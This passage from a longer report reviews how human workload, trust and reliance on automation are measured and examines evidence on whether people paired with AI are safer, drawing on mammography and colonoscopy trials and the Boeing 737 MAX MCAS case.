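| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance (0 is perfect) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 970 |

The workload score is 970 / 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which here gives 290 / 6, or about 48. Readers need to know which method produced the score.

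De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, found that use of the NASA-TLX had grown explosively while many rival questionnaires had been short-lived. Its popularity is weak evidence of its quality. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives it 38 per cent on a checklist of good practice in developing scales. For example, it passes the item on defining workload but fails the one on having ten test participants per initial question.

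Averaging the ratings also assumes, without good reason, that the steps on a scale are equal, so that going from 20 to 30 on frustration adds as much as going from 70 to 80. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) criticise the index from this angle in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*. *Design Matters* (2025) found that the design of the scales and the rounding of ratings also affect the results.

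A more basic objection is that people may be rating how difficult the task seemed rather than how much of their capacity it used. An expert may find a task difficult and still have attention to spare. The index can still be useful for comparing two displays with the same operators and the same form, because many of its peculiarities affect both displays' scores alike. It is much less suitable for setting a limit, such as a rule that no operator may score above 60.

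### Gaze, heart rate and brain activity

Eye trackers and body sensors record continuously without interrupting anyone. Researchers infer attention from how long and how often people look at a display, and workload from changes in heart rate, pupil size or the brain's electrical activity. These signals also respond to other things, such as light, which changes pupil size, and stress, which raises heart rate.

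The measures do not agree very well. Moens and colleagues describe a review that included ten studies comparing eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it. Four found a significant correlation for at least one eye-tracking measure. That criterion is easy to meet, because a researcher who tries several measures may find one that correlates by chance.

In *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (2014), Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber tested whether several physiological measures reflect a common underlying workload. They recorded brain activity, blood flow in the brain, heart activity and eye movements while 150 people performed four tasks in an unmanned-vehicle simulation. Several measures changed with task demands, but the researchers found no common factor behind them, only separate factors each tied to a single body system.

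A team could find that a new interface lowers workload according to a heart monitor but not according to brain recordings, even if both devices are working properly. *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) advises particular caution when assessing an individual operator. This complicates designs in which the automation takes over more work when sensors indicate that its user is overloaded, because they depend on a correct reading for one person at one moment.

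### Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the advice or leaving the autopilot on. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An overworked nurse may rely on a monitor she distrusts because she can't watch every patient, and a pilot may check an autopilot he trusts completely because company procedures require it.

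Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust (e.g. that the system is deceptive), and most of the others are positive (e.g. that it is reliable). To get a single score, researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12. Some instead report trust and distrust separately.

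One statement in the trust questionnaire is "I am familiar with the system", which someone could rate 7 after years of learning not to trust it. A larger problem for safety evaluation is that the questionnaire does not measure how good the system is, so a high score could reflect either justified or excessive trust. Even a person whose trust matches the system's average accuracy may accept its advice when it is wrong.

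### Scoring reliance with signal detection theory

To measure reliance, an experimenter needs cases in which the advice is right and cases in which it is wrong. *Signal detection theory* provides a way to score how well a person tells them apart, separately from how inclined the person is to accept advice in general. Here the *hit rate* is the share of correct advice that the person follows, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong advice that the person follows. The score is

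d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0, larger proportions give positive values, and smaller ones give negative values. A d' of 0 means the person follows wrong advice as readily as correct advice.

Suppose software tells airport screeners whether each of 100 bags contains a forbidden item, and is right about 80 of them. Screener A follows 72 of the 80 correct recommendations, a hit rate of 0.90, and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.40:

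d' = z(0.90) − z(0.40) = 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53

The table compares this screener with two others. Because a bag either contains a forbidden item or doesn't, a screener who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

| Screener | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement with software | d' | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 1.53 | 84 |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 68 |
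| C | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 50% | 1.53 | 66 |

Screeners A and B each agree with the software 80 per cent of the time. But A catches most of the software's mistakes and does better than it would alone, while B can't tell its good advice from its bad and does worse. The agreement rate can't reveal overreliance because it counts agreement with good and bad advice together. It can also rise simply because the software has improved.

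Screener C has the same d' as A but errs in the opposite direction, rejecting 32 correct recommendations. The *criterion* captures this tendency:

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The value of c is −0.51 for A, who leans towards accepting advice, and +0.51 for C, who leans towards rejecting it. Training people to be more sceptical might change c without changing d'. They would then catch more of the software's mistakes but also reject more of its good advice.

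The method needs many wrong recommendations to give a precise estimate. With only 20, A's false-alarm rate of 0.40 could easily reflect a true rate from about 0.2 to 0.6. Good systems make few mistakes, so experimenters often have to plant some, which may make participants warier than they would be at work. The formula also fails if someone follows all of the correct advice or none of the wrong advice, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to count 0 out of 20 as 0.5 out of 20.

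Following wrong advice is not always overreliance, since a screener might have made the same mistake unaided. To check, the experimenter can ask for an answer before showing the advice and see whether the answer changes. But people who have committed to an answer may treat the advice differently from people who see the advice before answering.

### The complacency experiments

People can also rely on automation by leaving it to monitor for problems. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested whether this makes people miss the problems the automation fails to detect. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a PC. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

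For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and varying the automation's reliability made no difference.

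The second result suggests that constant automation did not simply make people careless, because they missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention but not when they had nothing else to do. It can be sensible for a busy person to check a dependable monitor less often, and even a person who checks exactly often enough will miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki have argued that an experimenter needs to know how often the person should have checked before calling this complacency.

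A ten-minute usability test would have ended before the difference appeared. Testing the monitoring task by itself would also have missed it, however long the session.

### What happens as automation does more

A designer who adds automation wants to know whether the gains when it works outweigh the losses when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on this question in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. The degree rises when automation takes over more of one stage of the work, or when it moves on to a later stage. In a hospital, for example, the stages might be drawing attention to abnormal symptoms, combining them into a diagnosis, recommending a treatment, and delivering the drug through a pump.

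For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. Their statistic, Kendall's tau, is +1 if results always rise with automation, −1 if they always fall and 0 if there is no trend.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over by hand | 9 | −0.34 |
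| Workload reported by the person | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall farther. Results varied a lot around the average. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, showed no effect in four and rose in two.

The harm seemed greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Across this boundary, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers recommend keeping people involved in decisions if taking over by hand is a serious concern. This is a reasonable precaution, but the average is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a failure.

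Ranks also leave out the size of an effect, so a small but statistically significant loss counts as much as a disastrous one. A designer therefore can't use the meta-analysis to calculate how many failures would cancel out the everyday benefit. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They think a power plant is fundamentally different from a simple laboratory task and essentially unpredictable. They would rather study complex settings directly and derive design principles from them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off and argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some concerns about using it in design. Wickens co-authored both the meta-analysis and the scheme of stages it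 uses.

Studies disagree about how partially automated driving affects drivers' workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some found a poor level of workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

### Real states or labels after the fact?

Some researchers think the concepts are flawed as well as the instruments. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) call complacency a "folk model", an everyday idea presented as a scientific one. They argue that such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove these ideas wrong, and that people apply them far beyond the situations they were meant for. For example, if an investigator calls a crew complacent only because they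 failed to notice that their plane was off course, the investigator hasn't explained why they failed to notice.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, workload and trust in a 2008 reply to critics. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure these states through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish them from performance. They also rejected the charge that the concepts cannot be proved wrong.

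They have a good case on that last point when researchers measure situation awareness with SAGAT. The experimenter scores the answers without knowing how the task will end, so people with high scores could perform no better than others. For example, a review of studies in sport found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because physical ability matters so much in sport.

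Complacency is a harder concept to defend. The 1993 experiments tested a prediction that could have failed, and they showed that working conditions affect how many failures people catch. But the evidence that participants were complacent was that they caught fewer failures, which is also what complacency was supposed to explain. To show that complacency was the cause, researchers would need to measure it separately, for example by comparing how often people checked the gauges with how often they should have.

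The same problem affects part of Onnasch and colleagues' result on situation awareness. They used direct measures such as SAGAT, but they also counted errors like following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness. A link between awareness and failures is less informative when awareness was measured partly by those failures.

De Winter takes a middle position, arguing that concepts like workload need not correspond to anything real in the head as long as measuring them helps to predict what people will do. This would be enough for an engineer choosing between two displays. Critics object that these concepts are also used outside the laboratory, where investigators and courts now accuse people of "losing situation awareness" as though it were a cause of the accident or even a kind of negligence.

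Dekker and Hollnagel propose paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people do. In a later paper, *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), they argue that systems mostly work because people adapt to make up for design flaws. In one example, from a study of heart surgery, staff had to reconfigure a new patient monitor before every operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen. An evaluator who counted only missed alarms might have concluded that the monitor worked well.

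## How can one tell whether a person with AI is safer than either alone?

In the airport example, screener A got 84 of 100 bags right with the software's advice, and the software alone was right about 80, so the two together did better than the software alone. But we can't tell from these figures whether the software helped A, who might have got 90 right without it. To find out, evaluators need to test the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI on the same cases.

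Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that made all three measurements on several tasks, with the same kind of participants and the same screen layout. Two of the tasks came out like this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

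A study that didn't test the AI alone would have supported giving people the AI for both tasks, since they did better with it on each. But on the hotel reviews, the AI did better alone than when people could overrule it.

The relevant comparison depends on the decision. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital can't choose the AI alone, so it mainly needs to know whether its doctors do better with the AI than without it. If the person is there as a safeguard, the baseline is the AI alone, because the safeguard is supposed to improve on it. Accuracy is a poor measure of safety because it treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad, so an evaluation should report the two kinds of error separately.

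### When both miss the same danger

Suppose that an AI and a person check the same 100 dangers, and that a warning from either is enough to prevent harm. Harm then occurs only when both miss, and the probability of that is

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed)

Suppose the AI misses 10 of 100 dangers and the person, working alone, misses 20. If their misses are independent, the person also misses 20 per cent of the AI's ten, so two dangers get past both. But the dangers the AI misses may be unusually hard for the person too. If the person misses 60 per cent of them, six get past both.

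| | AI catches | AI misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses: person catches | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unrelated misses: person misses | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Related misses: person catches | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Related misses: person misses | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The totals are the same in both halves of the table, so someone who tested the person and the AI separately, and kept only their scores, could not tell a pair that misses 2 per cent from a pair that misses 6 per cent. With these scores, the pair could miss anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent.

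A person and an AI can miss the same danger for two reasons. Some dangers are hard for both to detect, such as a tumour that barely shows on an X-ray. The person may also look less carefully when the AI flags nothing. An evaluator can detect the first cause by having the person and the AI examine the cases separately, then comparing their misses. The second appears only when the person can see the AI's output, and it can also change the person's miss rate. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this kind of analysis to people reading X-ray films with a computer aid. They noted that most methods of assessing human reliability did not focus on such correlations.

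The formula still underestimates the pair's miss rate, because people sometimes dismiss correct warnings. If the person in the second half of the table dismissed 5 per cent of the AI's correct warnings, the pair's miss rate would rise by 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 percentage points, to 10.5 per cent, slightly higher than the AI's alone.

### A proposal to benchmark joint reliability

In February 2026, Nelu Radpour of Florida State University proposed in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that AI safety benchmarks should measure how reliable a person and an AI are together. The paper criticised LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The test's developers had concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy, partly because none scored above 70 per cent on identifying hazards. Radpour replied that a researcher who notices 80 per cent of hazards, helped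 by an AI that notices 70 per cent, would miss 6 per cent. A tired researcher who notices half would miss 15 per cent with the same AI, compared with 50 per cent alone.

Both results come from multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes the misses are unrelated. If the tired researcher leaned on the AI and missed 80 per cent of what it missed, the pair would miss 24 per cent. Radpour recognises that uncritical deference is the most dangerous case, and rightly asks future benchmarks to report error correlation and how often people act on the AI's warnings. But Radpour also expects an advisory AI's errors to be largely unrelated to lapses of human attention, and offers no experiment to show this.

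Breast screening provides some discouraging evidence. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study published in January 2026, examined the scores that a commercial AI gave to old mammograms (breast X-rays) from Norway's screening programme. The AI gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5 per cent of *interval cancers*, which come to light between screening rounds. So the AI did much worse on the cancers that people had also missed. Some of these were probably invisible at the time of screening, and neither a person nor an AI could have found them, but they still count as joint misses.

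Two people can also miss the same cases, so this problem is not specific to AI. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and others settle disagreements. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that the first reader in a Danish region found 63.7 per cent of cancers, including those that appeared within two years, and double reading found 73.9 per cent. If two such readers missed cancers independently, they would together miss about 13 per cent (0.363 × 0.363), but double reading missed 26 per cent. Arbitrators who overruled a correct reader may explain part of the gap, but independence is clearly a bad assumption here.

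### What the experiments add up to

The 2024 paper by Vaccaro and colleagues is the best-known attempt to combine the evidence. They collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

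People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, as with the birds, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, as with the hotel reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement mattered a great deal because in over 95 per cent of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments did not vary people's skill while holding everything else constant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

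Most of the AI in those studies predates today's models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The overall results hardly changed. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that allowed the comparison, they did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. This time, gains over the person alone were larger when the AI gave explanations and when the task was divided into separate parts for the person and the AI. The researchers call these findings exploratory.

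Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included the AI alone. Most researchers studying how people work with generative AI therefore still leave out the comparison that would show whether the person helps. The outcomes also range from speed to creative quality, and the results vary enormously between experiments, so one cannot predict from either average whether a particular doctor with a particular AI will miss fewer tumours.

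Some of the losses may come from how people combine the AI's opinion with their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but they also treated its opinion as independent of theirs. Two opinions based on the same shadow in an image are weaker evidence than two independent ones, so a radiologist who treats them as independent will be too confident when the AI agrees.

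### The Swedish screening trial

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three roles that AI can have in breast screening: an independent reader that replaces one of the two radiologists, a triage tool that sorts mammograms by risk, and an assistant that marks suspicious spots while the radiologist reads. The largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, combined triage with assistance. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the AI's marks were available to help them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

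The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI. But a screening method can find more cancers of one kind while missing more of another, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that it is safer. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which took two more years to count.

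Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported it in January 2026:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but this could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The study was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent. It narrowly met that goal, but did not show that AI lowers the rate. Even with so many women, the comparison rests on about 175 interval cancers, so a study must be very large to measure rare misses.

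The increase in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. On these figures, most of the additional cancers would not have come to light within two years. Two years of follow-up is too short to show whether finding them early saves lives or leads to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm.

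This study is about as strong a test of a joint system as one can expect. It involved real patients and ordinary staff, measured an outcome that matters, and included the procedure that decides who reads what. It is strong evidence that the new arrangement was not worse than the old one by more than the chosen margin, while requiring far less work. But the study did not compare a person with AI against each alone, because the control used two people and no group relied only on AI, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed to the result.

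ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer. Two radiologists and an AI each assessed the same mammograms, and the radiologists could not see the AI's results. Any of the three could send a case to a discussion that decided whether to recall the woman. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that two radiologists and the AI together did better than two radiologists alone.

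Even here, "AI alone" refers only to the first reading, since people still decided which women to recall. Those decisions affect any comparison between the AI's flags and the radiologists'. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that recalled women more often had cancer when the AI had flagged them than when a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been better, or the people deciding on recalls may have needed more convincing before they acted on them.

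Other studies suggest that the size of the benefit in MASAI may not be typical. In a Korean study where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8 per cent. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering just over a million screens and found no overall difference in detection between AI-supported and ordinary double reading. The 13 studies placed the AI in different roles, so their average result is weak evidence about any one role.

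### Radiologists who follow bad advice

In the laboratory, wrong AI advice can do a lot of damage. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

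| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is too large to dismiss, even among the most experienced. But they might have misread some of those 12 mammograms without advice, so we can't attribute the whole difference to overreliance.

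A smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, dealt with this by having nine readers rate the same 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings on their own, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Experience seems to have protected readers better than it did in mammography, but each group was so small that one expert who trusted the AI more could have changed the result.

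Changing one's mind after seeing the AI's assessment can be reasonable. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiologists in training why they had revised their mammogram ratings. In some cases the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and in others they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Changes made out of trust are more worrying because the trainees' confidence rose or fell without new evidence from the image.

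Similar results exist outside mammography. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. It also cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but misled people on hard cases.

### Why the trial and the experiments don't contradict each other

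The pathology result shows how both findings can be true. A reader experiment estimates how people perform when the AI is wrong, while a screening trial measures performance across all cases, so the AI's mistakes count only as often as they occur.

Take the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. With advice that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, as in the 40 test cases, they would be right in

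0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8 = 61.7 per cent

of cases. If the advice were wrong only 2 per cent of the time and they reacted to it in the same way, the figure would be

0.98 × 79.7 + 0.02 × 19.8 = 78.5 per cent.

They would be just as easily misled, but this would barely affect the average. They might react differently, though. People who rarely see the AI fail may check it less, as participants did in the complacency experiments. People in an experiment may also be more alert, or more careless, because no patient depends on them.

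The cases in a reader experiment also differ from those in real screening, where only a handful of women in every thousand have cancer and almost every reading ends with an all-clear. The experiment uses more suspicious images and more wrong advice. Like Sarter and Woods's simulated flight, it is therefore better for finding a weakness than for estimating how much harm the weakness does.

A hospital deciding whether to adopt the MASAI arrangement should therefore give the trial more weight than the reader experiments, because the trial's result already includes any harm from misplaced trust. But that result applies to the AI version, population and staff in the trial. If an update or a new X-ray machine makes the AI wrong more often, the favourable result may no longer hold, and the reader experiments suggest that radiologists can't be relied on to catch the additional errors.

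### Whether people lose their skill

None of these measurements account for changes in the person's ability over time. If working with AI erodes that ability, the person will catch less of what the AI misses.

The Polish study *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) brought this worry to wide attention. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres who performed colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma,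 a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

In a trial that compared only the last two rows, the AI would appear to raise the share by 2.9 percentage points. Detection was lower than in the first row both with and without the AI, although only the fall without it was statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their control groups were already used to it. The three-way comparison has the same problem, since a person who normally works with AI may perform worse alone than one who has never used it.

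The same numbers are also consistent with the AI having helped. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mostly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients off the waiting list. If busier doctors searched less thoroughly, detection would have fallen on all days, and the AI would have made up for some of the drop. The researchers could have checked this against how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, but they had no data on that.

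Another reason for caution is that the study compared different patients before and after, although the drop in detection remained after adjusting for age and sex. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy stayed the same, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a change.

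In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He thought they might have changed their habits instead. The study's design supports him, because the AI was off for almost half of the later colonoscopies, so the doctors still got plenty of practice without it. Bainbridge's account of skills fading through disuse doesn't fit this very well. It would fit better if the doctors had begun to wait for the AI's marks and kept waiting on days when there were none.

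In a letter replying to the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job once a tool reliably takes over one part, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate monitoring of performance with and without it. In their response, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

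In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They analysed 5,013 colonoscopies in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Inexperienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9 per cent of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5 per cent with it, and 36.3 per cent after losing it. The rates for experienced doctors hardly changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it.

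This is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The inexperienced group also took about two years to complete the trial, and ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss. Three of its seven doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher odds of finding a polyp, so a moderate loss remains possible.

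AI might help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI went on to perform better than those trained without it. But they studied only six doctors and used past records instead of assigning the training at random.

A more informative trial would randomly assign doctors, rather than days, to work with or without AI for several months. All of them would then work without it for a few weeks, while researchers kept their workloads similar and recorded how long they inspected the bowel. If the AI group did worse at first but caught up within days, habit would be the likely cause, and a reminder to search as though the AI were off might be enough. If they stayed worse for weeks, they would probably need retraining, and the hospital would need a plan for days when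 the AI is down.

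## What do regulators require, and how much can their tests show?

Before an airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show that it will stay safe when something fails. For many failures, the safety case includes a prediction that the pilots will notice and correct the problem. Boeing tested such a prediction for the 737 MAX with pilots in a simulator, but the simulation left out much of what they would see and hear in a real failure.

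The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. A high reading from just one of the plane's two angle sensors was enough to make MCAS tilt the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

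### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined Boeing's safety analysis after two crashes. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of Boeing's assumptions: pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls; they would not need exceptional skill or strength; they would act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls; and they would follow memorised emergency procedures.

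Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US. In 2020, a US House committee reported that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator.

Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", meaning that it might reduce the crew's control of the plane or increase their workload. The two worse categories, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", have stricter requirements for design, procedures and training.

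To check the classification, Boeing had pilots fly an engineering simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. The trim wheel turned, the controls grew heavier and the nose dropped. But Boeing did not simulate anything that could have caused the movement. In a real plane, a faulty angle sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in flight would therefore have several problems at once, with no indication that they shared a cause, while the pilots in the simulator had one fairly clear problem to solve.

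### Three crews with the same problem

The problem first appeared on a Lion Air flight in October 2018. After the stabiliser moved automatically several times, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

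A different crew flew the same plane on 29 October. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots kept countering it with the switches on the control wheel. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a false angle reading and instruct pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew got a false reading shortly after takeoff. They discussed the cutout switches after the second automatic movement, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the electric motor responded to the pilots' trim switches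 again, which suggests that someone had reconnected it. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

The crews of the three flights each responded differently, and none carried out the expected procedure at the first automatic movement. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as saying that the crews in the two accidents did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Three flights can't show what share of pilots would have coped, but they refute the assumption that trained pilots will respond correctly at once. The new instructions were already in force when the Ethiopian flight crashed, which is a reason not to rely on a better manual.

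### What changed afterwards

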